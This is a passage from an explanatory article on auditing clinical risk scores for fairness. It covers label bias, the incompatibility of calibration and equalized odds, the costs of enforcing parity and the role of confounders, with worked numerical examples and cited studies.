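| Women, if the undiagnosed score like healthy women | 10 of 50 | 30% | 42.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Women, if the undiagnosed score in between | 20 of 50 | 20% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Women, if the undiagnosed score like diagnosed women | 35 of 50 | 30% | 30% | 23% | 20% |

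If the undiagnosed women score like healthy women, an audit will find that the score satisfies equalized odds. The score flags 105 of the 150 diagnosed women (70%) and 170 of the 850 women recorded as healthy (20%), the same rates as for men. But it flags only 115 of the 200 women who have heart disease, diagnosed or not, so it misses 42.5% of them.

The opposite error occurs when the undiagnosed women score in between. The score then works equally well for both sexes, but in the audit it appears to miss 20% of sick women and 30% of sick men. A practice that raised the women's threshold in response would create a real gap at the women's expense. If the undiagnosed women score like diagnosed women, the score appears to have a higher false positive rate for women, but the extra "false" positives are women who have heart disease.

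The conclusion of the argument for separation may not hold even when records are equally good for both sexes. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women have heart disease, that doctors miss one case in four in both sexes, and that undiagnosed patients score like diagnosed ones. The measured false negative rate could be 30% and the measured false positive rate about 23% in both sexes, even though the true false positive rate is 15% for men and 20% for women. The measured rates hide this difference because a larger share of the flagged men recorded as healthy are actually sick.

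The argument therefore also needs a premise about who goes undiagnosed. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that equalized odds on the record implies equal true positive rates for the true outcome if mislabelling is equally common in every group. The proof assumes that the score contains no information about the true outcome beyond what the record contains, so undiagnosed patients score like healthy ones. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the chance of mislabelling depends only on a patient's true condition and group, so undiagnosed patients score like diagnosed ones. Under this assumption, they show that sufficiency on the record carries over to the true outcome if mislabelling is equally common in every group, but the heart disease example shows that separation may not. Doctors probably miss mild and unusual cases more often, so undiagnosed patients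 would score somewhere between healthy and diagnosed ones.

### Treatment that prevents the outcome

An accurate record can still be a poor measure of need. Suppose a risk score flags a patient for review, and a doctor changes the patient's drugs in time to prevent an emergency admission. The record correctly shows no admission, so an audit counts the flag as a false positive.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in a rich district and 200 of 1,000 in a poor one would have an emergency admission without a review. The score flags 140 of the 200 in each district, so it misses 30% in both. Reviews of the flagged people prevent 80 admissions in the rich district, where follow-up care is good, but only 20 in the poor one. The rich district is left with 120 admissions, of which the score flagged 60, and the poor district with 180, of which it flagged 120. The measured false negative rate is therefore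 50% in the rich district and 33% in the poor one. The rates differ because reviews work better in the rich district, but an auditor might conclude that the score is less accurate there.

This problem affects any score already in use. Obermeyer and colleagues could use health measures from the year after scoring only because they had first checked that the programme had no large effect on those measures.

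Bad treatment can also cause the event. Paulus and Kent give the example of models that predict death in intensive care. Doctors might use these models to judge whether further treatment is futile. The relevant risk is the risk of death under ideal care, but the data record deaths under the care patients received. Patients who resemble those treated in worse hospitals will therefore appear more likely to die. If doctors then withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, more of them will die, and the next model trained on this data will predict even higher risks.

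Auditors can overlook this even when they know that outcomes may be biased. In *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, Carbunaru, Neshatvar and colleagues (2024) advise against using separation when the outcome may be prone to bias. They find no major concern about bias in their own data and use equalized odds to audit predictions of five-year survival after surgery. Death is hard to misrecord, but they also note that the likelihood and timing of treatment for bladder cancer differ by sex and race, so a death may reflect late treatment as well as severe disease. This distinction matters little if the score is used to tell patients their chances under the care they will actually get, but it would matter if a hospital used the score to decide who needed more care.

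### Outcomes that depend on access

A hospital admission requires a patient to seek care and a doctor to admit them. Paulus and Kent point out that the thresholds for both may differ between groups. These differences also affect scores that use earlier diagnoses or admissions as inputs, as SPARRA does. Someone who avoids hospitals may therefore have a low score and no admission despite being seriously ill. Similarly, when undiagnosed women score like healthy ones, equal measured rates hide a real gap.

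Poor access can also increase admissions, because people who can't see a family doctor may end up in an emergency department. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients had 0.35 emergency visits a year, against 0.19 for White patients, even though they had fewer outpatient visits. Emergency admissions could therefore overstate or understate a deprived group's need, depending on which kind of care is hardest to get.

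Diagnoses depend on access to tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe how a model underestimates a group's risk when doctors test that group less often and developers treat untested patients as healthy. The low predictions then reinforce the decision not to test. Paulus and Kent describe the reverse in affluent areas, where more screening finds more thyroid and breast cancers. A model trained on these diagnoses could direct even more screening to people who already get plenty.

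### Detecting and correcting label bias

Comparing a score's performance across groups will not reveal label bias, because the auditor checks the score against the same faulty outcome. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, conclude that detecting such errors requires knowing how the bias arose. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows this problem in models that outline objects in images, for which correct labels were available. As the researchers corrupted more of the labels in a set of face images, the measured gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

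Collecting more data of the same kind is unlikely to help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that mislabelling a disadvantaged group's positive cases harmed fairness considerably more than having few members of the group in the data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that adding predictors can make the problem worse. For example, people who live far from a clinic might need more care but have lower costs. Including distance in a model that predicts costs would then lower their scores.

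The most direct remedy is a better label, as in the care-management algorithm. If none exists, researchers can model how cases enter the record. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) did this for chronic kidney disease, for which the odds of a urine test within six months were about ten times higher for patients with diabetes. The method estimates how many patients without diabetes would have had a diagnosis under different testing. By this estimate, there were 1.55 cases for every one that an uncorrected model predicted, and the correction brought the ratio to 1.01. Results from simulated data are stronger evidence that the method works, because the true number of cases is unknown in real records. In the simulations, the correction lowered the ratio in the underdiagnosed group from 1.34 to 1.02.

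An auditor who does not know how outcomes were recorded can still calculate how far the true gap might be from the measured one. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) did this for COMPAS, supposing that enough reoffending by White defendants had gone unrecorded to make the true reoffending rates equal for Black and White defendants. Under most of the assumptions it tested, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than measured, and no assumption closed the gaps on every measure.

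The auditor can do the same calculation for the women with heart disease. If the measured false negative rate is 30% and the record omits one case in four, the true rate is 22.5% if the score flagged all 50 undiagnosed women and 47.5% if it flagged none. The men's rate of 30% is within this range, so the auditor cannot tell which sex has the higher false negative rate.

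## Why accurate risk scores usually fail separation

Suppose the recorded outcome perfectly measures need in every group, and the score gives each patient's exact risk. The score will usually still fail separation, because high risk is more common in some groups than in others.

### An exact score with unequal error rates

Suppose every patient has a true risk of either 40% or 10%, the score gives that risk exactly, and a practice treats everyone who scores above 30%. Groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. Half of group A has a 40% risk, perhaps because its members are older, compared with a fifth of group B.

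| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 40% risk (all treated) | 500, of whom 200 have the outcome | 200, of whom 80 have the outcome |
| Patients at 10% risk (none treated) | 500, of whom 50 have the outcome | 800, of whom 80 have the outcome |
| Base rate | 250 / 1,000 = 25% | 160 / 1,000 = 16% |
| True positive rate | 200 / 250 = 80% | 80 / 160 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 300 / 750 = 40% | 120 / 840 = 14% |
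| Positive predictive value | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 200 = 40% |

The practice misses half of the outcomes in group B but only a fifth in group A, even though it treats patients with the same risk the same way. Every patient it misses in either group has a 10% risk. These patients account for a larger share of the outcomes in group B because group B has more of them.

To raise the true positive rate in group B to 80%, the practice would have to treat 60% of B's patients at 10% risk, while leaving A's patients at the same risk untreated. The false positive rate in group B would then rise from 14% to 66%, well above A's 40%. A threshold of 30% means accepting at most 2.3 needless treatments for each useful one, but group B would have 552 needless treatments and 128 useful ones, or 4.3 to one. By that standard, group B would be better off with no treatment at all.

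Equalized odds requires the false positive rates to match as well. The two groups' ROC curves cross at a true positive rate of 59% and a false positive rate of 29%. To reach this point, the practice would have to withhold treatment at random from 132 of A's patients at 40% risk and give it to 141 of B's patients at 10% risk.

### The incompatibility results

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if base rates differ between groups, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot satisfy balance for both the positive and the negative class unless it predicts perfectly.

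The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the mean score among its members who have the outcome, and x the mean score among those who do not. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of outcomes, so the mean score equals the base rate:

p = p·y + (1 − p)·x

If y is below 1, this rearranges to:

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side is the odds of the outcome, which differ whenever base rates differ. The left-hand side must then differ too, so x and y cannot both be the same in the two groups. The only exception is a perfect score, with y = 1 and x = 0. In the example, group A has mean scores of y = 34% and x = 22%, and its odds of the outcome are 0.33. Group B has mean scores of y = 25% and x = 14%, and its odds are 0.19.

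Separation implies both kinds of balance, so an imperfect score that is calibrated within each group must fail it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result to scores that satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. The extension replaces each score with the outcome rate among the patients who have it. Under sufficiency, this rate is the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated in both and the original proof applies. The paper also shows that when base rates differ, a score can satisfy both separation and independence only if it contains no information about the outcome.

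A related theorem concerns yes/no decisions. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that groups with different base rates generally cannot have equal predictive values and equal error rates. A fraction p × TPR of a group are true positives and (1 − p) × FPR are false positives, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two, which gives:

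FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds of the outcome. Given the base rates of groups A and B, A's false positive rate would have to be 1.75 times B's. The false positive rates can be equal only if there are no false positives or the decision flags nobody who has the outcome.

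Paulus and Kent illustrate the conflict with a test that has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. In a group where 20% of patients have the outcome, 50% of those who test positive have it, as do about 6% of those who test negative. In a group where 30% have the outcome, these figures rise to about 63% and 10% if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Keeping the figures at 50% and 6% in the second group would nearly double its false positive rate, from 20% to 39%.

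The trade-off also appears in real models. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (2025) reports that a race-specific model corrected an underestimate of Black patients' risk and improved parity in calibration and predictive value, but had higher sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients.

### Scores and decisions

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that these theorems are often misread to mean that a score calibrated in every group can never lead to decisions with equal error rates. The theorems only rule out combinations of properties of the score alone or of the decision alone. In the example, the score remains exact when the practice randomizes treatment to achieve equalized odds, but the practice no longer treats patients with equal risk alike.

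A calibrated score can have the same sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold in two groups with different outcome rates, although Paulus and Kent write that a well-calibrated model never will. Their own numbers provide a counterexample. Suppose a score assigns patients who test positive a risk of 50% in the low-rate group and 63% in the high-rate group, and assigns those who test negative 6% and 10%. This score is calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 30% gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% in both. This is possible because flagged patients in the high-rate group are at higher risk than flagged patients in the low-rate group. Different outcome rates make separation impossible for an imperfect, calibrated score, but they only make equalized odds at a common threshold unlikely.

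Improving calibration is therefore not a reliable way to close a gap in error rates. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested two corrections on simulated patients with 16 diseases. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced the violation of equalized odds in all 48 runs, while recalibrating the score within each group reduced it in only 19.

### Error rates and the shape of the risk distribution

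*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that gaps in error rates have deep statistical limitations as a measure of fairness, though people understandably read them as a sign of a faulty algorithm or faulty data. A group's error rate is an average over all its members with the same outcome, including patients so far from the threshold that their treatment was never in doubt, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality, because the marginal patients are those close to the threshold, whose treatment depends on where it is set.

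Suppose a new vaccine lowers the risk of low-risk patients in group A from 10% to 2%, and the score remains exact. The practice still treats the same 500 people, but group A now has only 210 outcomes, and the practice catches 200 of them. The true positive rate in group A rises from 80% to 95%, and the gap with group B grows from 30 to 45 percentage points. The treatment of group B has not changed, yet an auditor would report that the disparity had increased by half. If 1,000 people with no risk joined group B, its false positive rate would fall from 14% to 7%, even though the same number of patients would be treated needlessly.

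Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the example of diabetes screening. There are enough blood tests for everyone, but a test takes time, and people who knew they did not have diabetes would rather skip it. The value of a screening policy is then the sum of its value to each person. If the burdens and benefits of a test are the same in both groups, testing is worthwhile above the same risk threshold in both. Requiring equal error rates means testing some people who would be better off without a test, or not testing some who would benefit. The group the requirement was meant to protect may be the one harmed, as group B was when the practice equalized true positive rates.

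This is a strong objection to equalizing error rates as an end in itself, but a weaker one to measuring them, because a poor score can also produce a gap in error rates. The example assumes that the score is exact, but an auditor has to check this.

### Is separation a reasonable demand on a score?

Petersen and colleagues go further and conclude that separation is not a suitable fairness criterion for risk scores. They judge a score separately from the decisions people base on it, because the decision threshold may be unknown or may change, and sometimes a doctor reads the score without applying a threshold. A score is meant to predict risk accurately, so they consider it fair if it is about equally informative for every group. They ask for similar calibration across groups and a similar ability to distinguish patients with the outcome from those without it, which they usually measure by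 the AUC.

A score can give every patient's true risk and still fail separation. In one constructed example, such a score has the same ROC curve in two groups with base rates of two thirds and one third. But a given threshold falls at a different point on the curve in each group, so the error rates differ. Making this score satisfy separation would mean giving some patients a number that is not their true risk.

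The argument against separation is sound if people use the score as a probability. A patient deciding whether to take a drug needs to know the chance of a heart attack, and making that number less accurate to equalize error rates does not help. But the AUC has the same weakness as error rates. The exact score in the example has an AUC of 0.70 in group A and 0.68 in group B. If every patient in a third group had the same true risk, the AUC there would be 0.5, no better than guessing, even though no score could do better. Corbett-Davies and colleagues therefore include the AUC among the measures they criticize. A difference in AUC can mean that the score is less informative for one group or that risk varies less within that group.

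### What enforcing parity costs

The theorems do not show how large the losses are in practice. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measured them in 25 combinations of database, outcome and demographic characteristic. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, using cohorts of about 26,000, 199,000 and 8.1 million patients from three American databases. They added a training penalty for differences between groups' scores and increased its weight in ten steps.

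With few exceptions, a heavier penalty for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily reduced performance in every group. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. In one model of readmission, the heaviest penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes even increased the violation, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

Without any penalty, the readmission model at Stanford's hospitals had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, with small calibration errors in all three groups. Adding a penalty for violating independence, rather than separation, raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69, which suggests that the original model was not the best possible for them. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah warn that their penalties may exaggerate the trade-offs, and that methods which impose parity as a strict constraint might reduce performance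 less.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, then examined what such losses mean for patients. They estimated the ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke and fatal heart disease among insured Americans aged 40 to 75, to guide decisions about cholesterol-lowering statins. They measured net benefit at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, comparing the events that treatment prevents with the harm it causes on a single scale.

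In the ordinary model, true and false positive rates were both higher in groups where the disease was more common. They were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, the same pattern as in groups A and B. Penalizing violations of equalized odds narrowed these gaps but lowered the AUC in every group. A small penalty did little harm and improved calibration, but a large one clearly reduced net benefit for every group.

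Most of that loss came from poor calibration. The heaviest penalties pushed the scores towards the average, so the model overestimated the risk of low-risk patients and underestimated that of high-risk patients. A clinic could recover part of the benefit by moving its thresholds to correct for this, but that would also change the error rates that the penalty had equalized. Even with corrected thresholds, no penalized model did better than the ordinary one. The experiment assumed that records were equally accurate for all groups and that any number of patients could have a statin.

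Later work on stroke risk found a similar trade-off. In *Predictive Accuracy of Stroke Risk Prediction Models Across Black and White Race*, Hong, Pencina and colleagues (2023) compared existing models and found that they ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than White patients. A 2026 review, *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, gives the models' concordance index as 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and 0.76 for White patients. In *Exploring trade-offs in equitable stroke risk prediction*, Engelhard, Wojdyla and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on three American cohorts and tested them on held-out patients and a fourth cohort. Some networks had a constraint that made predictions more similar between Black and White people, some had none, and others did not use race.

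The constrained models ranked patients from different groups better but were less well calibrated within each group. Models without race fell between the two. Engelhard and colleagues conclude that the choice of model depends on the benefits and harms of the intended use.

*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller loss of accuracy. Its models predicted whether an emergency department patient would be admitted to hospital, using 160,016 visits to an adult hospital in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital. The training method reduced the highest false negative rate among groups defined by combinations of ethnicity and gender, and kept overall accuracy high.

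The average false negative rate across these groups fell from 14.2% to 12.5% at the adult hospital and from 10.8% to 10.2% at the children's hospital. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of its original value at both hospitals. The children's hospital model lost some precision (positive predictive value), mainly at very high thresholds.

This does not contradict the earlier experiments, because Lett and colleagues did not require equal error rates. They chose to improve the worst rate partly because a model can achieve parity by getting worse for the groups it serves best. The stable AUC is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can miss fewer patients by giving everyone higher scores, which leaves the AUC unchanged but causes more false alarms. Including overall accuracy in the training objective limits this. About 14% of Black patients' visits to the adult hospital ended in admission,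 compared with 39% of White patients' visits. With base rates this different, full separation would have been incompatible with calibration.

### When care is scarce

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' diabetes example and the statin experiment both involve care that is available to anyone who would benefit. Paulus and Kent call such decisions non-polar, because neither a high nor a low prediction is always better for the patient. A patient choosing between a stent and bypass surgery wants an accurate risk estimate, and so does the doctor. A prediction is polar if the patient would always prefer one end of the scale. People want a high score when a hospital is rationing organs, intensive care beds or places on a disease management programme, and a low one when the authorities are using the score for compulsory psychiatric treatment or quarantine.

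Paulus and Kent argue that fairness criteria such as equal error rates are relevant only to polar decisions, where people have competing claims. For non-polar decisions, they consider unbiased predictions enough. Doctors use the same estimates of kidney function to set drug doses, a non-polar decision, and to decide who joins the transplant waiting list, a polar one. A review with a family doctor is closer to a polar decision if appointments are scarce and most patients would welcome one.

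Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, also argue that the right criterion depends on how the scores are used. They start from a philosophical definition of discrimination, one part of which is that a practice makes members of a group worse off than others. In their example of a recommendation system, scores that mean different things for different groups make members of one group worse off. In another example, they argue that such scores harm neither group because the error rates are equal.

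Now suppose that everyone in groups A and B would welcome the treatment, and that the practice has 700 places. The earlier objection about needless treatment is much weaker here, because patients at 10% risk want a place too. Members of group B have 39% of the outcomes but get 29% of the places. Petersen and colleagues reject separation for scores, but they accept that ranking patients by an accurate and equally informative score can distribute scarce care unfairly in this way. A patient in group B who will have the outcome has a 50% chance of a place, compared with 80% for such a patient in group A. The argument for separation in allocating care is that this inequality is unfair.

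Equalizing the true positive rates with the same 700 places would mean moving 135 places from patients in group A at 40% risk to patients in group B at 10% risk. The treatment would then reach 13 more people with the outcome in group B and 54 fewer in group A. Whether that is fairer is a moral question, but 40 more people with the outcome would go untreated.

It may be better to respond to the gap by looking for information that the score lacks. An exact score gives the average risk among patients who look the same in the data, but their individual risks can differ. Suppose a new blood test shows that 160 of the 800 patients in group B with a score of 10% have a 40% risk, and that the other 640 have a 2.5% risk. The old score was calibrated, since 80 of the 800 would have the outcome either way, but the practice could not use it to identify the 160 patients at higher risk. Petersen and colleagues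 found a related problem in a model of depression risk built from national registry data. Its AUC ranged from about 0.6 to 0.75 across groups. Groups whose outcomes were harder to predict had fewer extreme scores, so their patients tended to reach the top of the list later.

With the blood test, 860 patients across the two groups would have a 40% risk, and the practice could draw lots among them for the 700 places. The true positive rate would be 65% in group A and 73% in group B. The treatment would reach 280 people who have the outcome, the same number as before the test. It would have reached 240 if the practice had equalized the rates using the old score.

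## When age, sex, race or deprivation confounds a comparison

The practice with the exact score and the 30% threshold caught 80% of the outcomes in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose A and B are ethnic groups and the patients at 40% risk are the older ones. The practice treats every older patient and no younger patient in either group, so an auditor who compares patients of the same age finds no gap between the groups. Age does not cause ethnicity, so it is a confounder here only in the loose sense.

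### Two senses of "confounder"

In the strict sense, confounding arises in studies of how an exposure affects an outcome. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, uses a survey of 3,013 people in England. HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes, was 2.7 mmol/mol lower in those who met the World Health Organization's recommendation on physical activity. Adjusting for age, sex and education reduced the difference to 1.8 mmol/mol. Ageing makes people less active and also raises HbA1c, so part of the original difference was due to age.

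Each arrow in a causal diagram represents a direct effect. Here, arrows run from age to both activity and HbA1c. Together they form a backdoor path, a route from exposure to outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the exposure. Adjusting for age blocks this path.

Statisticians traditionally used the looser sense, in which a confounder is any variable that comes before the exposure, is associated with it, and is associated with the outcome among people with the same exposure. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition is inadequate for causal questions because adjusting for some of these variables creates bias instead of removing it. They propose that a confounder is a member of some minimal set of variables, meaning that adjusting for the whole set removes all confounding but leaving out any member would not.

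Much research on health inequality uses "confounder" in the loose sense, as fairness audits do. Batterson, Goldenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of neighborhood-level racial and economic segregation on low-risk cesarean delivery*, studied 385,825 births in California. They state that age is by definition not a confounder of race, but they adjust for it because it affects the chance of a caesarean and differs between racial groups. Mothers who identified as both Black and White (Biracial) had a median age of 25, compared with 29 for White mothers. The two groups' caesarean rates were almost the same, at 25.5% and 25.0%. After adjustment for age, the rate for Biracial mothers was about four percentage points higher at each of three levels of neighbourhood segregation, so their younger age had hidden most of the difference.

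This adjustment compares mothers of the same age. It does not estimate the causal effect of race, which would require imagining the same mother with a different race. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, note that researchers have argued for decades over whether imagining this makes sense. An auditor can avoid that argument, but still needs a causal diagram to know what holding a variable fixed will remove from the comparison.

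### One variable in several roles

Brown and colleagues audited error rates by age, whereas the Californian study adjusted for age. Roy and colleagues' audit tool compares patients by age, sex, race and neighbourhood deprivation in turn. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) compares groups by age, sex, race and education, and treats clinical risk factors as the possible confounders.

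A variable's role therefore depends on the comparison. The table gives the most plausible diagrams for a score that predicts emergency admissions.

| Variable held fixed | Comparing ethnic groups | Comparing poor and rich districts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Confounder in the loose sense: neither age nor ethnicity causes the other | Strict confounder, if age affects income and so where people live |
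| Sex | Confounder in the loose sense, if one group has a larger share of men | Strict confounder, if sex affects income and so where people live |
| Deprivation | Disputed: possibly a confounder at birth, a mediator in adulthood | The characteristic under audit |
| Illness burden | Mediator, if disadvantage makes people ill | Disputed: a mediator if poverty causes illness, a confounder if illness causes poverty |

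Deprivation is the most disputed of these variables. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues write that a person's socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race, because earlier social and historical processes shaped both. Position in adulthood is more clearly a mediator, because race affects deprivation through discrimination in work and housing, and deprivation then affects illness and admission. Adjusting for adult deprivation removes that pathway from the comparison. *Issues to Consider When Measuring and Applying Socioeconomic Position Quantitatively* reports a similar objection by the sociologist James Nazroo, that researchers who treat socioeconomic position as a confounder hide its influence on migrants' health.

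Researchers often adjust for race or socioeconomic position without giving a reason. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues reviewed 836 empirical studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published from 2013 to 2016. They found that 515 controlled for one or both, and only about a third of these explained why.

Illness burden is usually a mediator in comparisons of ethnic groups. Batterson and colleagues treat high blood pressure, diabetes and body weight this way, and estimate that being overweight or obese accounted for 19% to 22% of the difference in caesareans between Black and White mothers. Deprivation can cause illness, but illness can also cause deprivation, because people who fall ill may lose their jobs. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues judge that most of the evidence favours poverty causing illness, but both effects can occur in the same district.

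A gap that shrinks after adjustment does not establish the role of the variable adjusted for. When Ho added long-term conditions to the model of physical activity, the difference in HbA1c fell from 1.7 to 1.4. This adjustment corrects the estimate if long-term conditions make people inactive and raise HbA1c, but distorts it if inactivity and high HbA1c cause the conditions. Whether an audit may hold a mediator fixed is a separate and partly ethical question.

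### Conditioning on the outcome

Separation compares patients with the same outcome, so age can affect the comparison even when the groups have the same age distribution. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, half of them older. Group A lives beside a busy road, and the pollution raises every member's risk of an emergency admission by ten percentage points.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
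| Admissions among 500 younger people | 75 (15%) | 25 (5%) |
| Admissions among 500 older people | 125 (25%) | 75 (15%) |
| Older people's share of the group | 50% | 50% |
| Older people's share of admissions | 62.5% | 75% |

Age and group are unrelated in the population but related among admitted patients. Many admissions in group A are of younger people whom the pollution made ill, while more of those in group B are due to age. Admission, the outcome, is a collider, meaning a common effect of age and pollution, so looking only at admitted patients creates an association between the two.

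Suppose a score uses only age and flags every older patient. It flags 75% of the patients who had an admission in group B but 62.5% in group A, and about 47% of the patients without an admission in both groups. It fails separation even though age has the same distribution in both groups. An auditor who wants to know whether age could explain a gap in false negative rates should therefore compare the ages of the patients who had an admission, because ages in the whole population may match even when theirs differ.

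If the pollution had instead doubled everyone's risk, older people would make up 75% of admissions in both groups. The association would then appear among patients without an admission, and the false positive rate would be 44% in group A and 47% in group B.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, use loans to make the general argument. In their example, the interest rate affects repayment and is unrelated to race, but a prediction based only on the interest rate still fails separation. They argue that this is normal, because predictions use features that come before the outcome, and the outcome also depends on chance. Two patients with the same outcome can have had quite different risks, so comparing patients with the same outcome does not remove the association between group and score.

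They conclude that separation is a fundamentally unhelpful criterion. They would instead compare people with the same underlying risk θ, and require R ⊥ A | θ. Nobody knows θ, so they suggest using a second prediction, believed to be more accurate, in its place.

A gap can still be informative. In the pollution example, the lower true positive rate in group A was a sign that the score ignored a cause of illness in that group. Holding age fixed would have hidden this, because the score flags all older patients and no younger ones, so it has no gap at any given age. The same is true of any score calculated from age alone, however badly it serves group A.

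### Four ways in which groups can differ

Whether an accurate score satisfies separation depends on how the data arise. In their 2025 work on comparing model performance across subgroups, Pfohl and colleagues distinguish cases where the features X lead to the outcome from cases where the outcome produces the features. An emergency admission score is an example of the first, because age and earlier illness come before the admission. A model that finds pneumonia on an X-ray is an example of the second, because the pneumonia causes the shadow on the image.

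In their diagrams, a double-headed arrow represents an unobserved cause that is distributed differently across the groups. Such a cause is close to what "confounder" loosely means. The diagrams have no arrow from group to the features or the outcome.

When features lead to the outcome, Pfohl and colleagues define two simple cases:

- **Covariate shift:** the groups have different features, but the same features mean the same risk in each. For example, one district has more old and chronically ill residents, but two people with the same age and illnesses have the same chance of an admission in either district. The exact score with the 30% threshold was an example of this.
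- **Outcome shift:** the groups have the same mix of features, but the same features mean different risks. Two districts might have the same ages and diagnoses, while damp housing, which the records omit, sends more asthma patients to hospital in one of them.

When the outcome produces the features, there are two more:

- **Label shift:** the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a set of chest X-rays in which more of the men than of the women have the disease.
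- **Presentation shift:** the disease is equally common but looks different. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe districts that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same condition looks more advanced on scans from one district.

Real data usually combine several of these. Breast cancer, for example, is much rarer in men than in women, and Jones and colleagues note that differences in breast density also affect how it appears.

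Pfohl and colleagues then ask which criteria the best possible score is guaranteed to satisfy, depending on whether it uses group as an input.

| Case | Best score without group | Best score with group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome shift | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Label shift | Separation | Sufficiency |
| Presentation shift | Neither | Sufficiency |

The best predictive score is guaranteed to satisfy separation only under label shift, and only if it does not use group membership. Under label shift, patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group. Any score calculated from those features alone, accurate or not, therefore has the same distribution across groups for these patients.

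Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B have pneumonia. In both groups, an X-ray shows a shadow in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. A score that uses only the shadow gives everyone who has one a risk of 59%, because that is the share of patients with a shadow, across both groups, who have pneumonia. With a threshold of 50%, the score flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it in each group.

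But a patient with a shadow has a 67% chance of pneumonia in group A and a 47% chance in group B. A model that also includes the patient's group gives these correct probabilities. The same threshold then flags every patient with a shadow in group A and nobody in group B. The true positive rate is 80% in group A and zero in group B, so the model no longer satisfies separation.

A model can also learn a patient's group without receiving it as an input. Gaur and colleagues report that Sybil, a model that estimates lung cancer risk from CT scans, could identify a participant's sex and smoking status from the scan. If images reveal the group, their distribution differs between groups even among patients with the same disease. Pure label shift is therefore probably rare in medical imaging. In an admission score such as SPARRA, the features mostly come before the outcome. An auditor should not expect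 either kind of model to satisfy separation, even a very good one.

What adjustment can achieve also depends on which of the four cases applies. Under covariate shift, if a score does not use group, its performance gap comes entirely from differences in the features, so holding all the features fixed closes the gap. Holding only age fixed may leave a gap if the groups also differ in illness. Under outcome or presentation shift, some of the gap will generally remain even when all the features are held fixed. Pfohl and colleagues test this by weighting patients so that the groups' features match. They warn that under covariate shift, this closes the gap for a poor score that ignores group just as it does for the best score.

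In a test of the method on census data from California, the features accounted for more of the racial differences in how well a model predicted income than in how well it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. This is evidence against covariate shift, because people with the same recorded features had different chances of enrolment depending on their group.

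Such a test cannot show why the chances differ. Jones and colleagues argue that opposing causal models can fit any dataset equally well but require different fairness measures. In two of their examples, the data show the same pattern, a disease that is more common in one group, but the causes differ. Alzheimer's disease is more common among older patients because age is a real risk factor, while skin disease is more common among patients from one racial group because of unequal access to clinics.

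### Selection into the data

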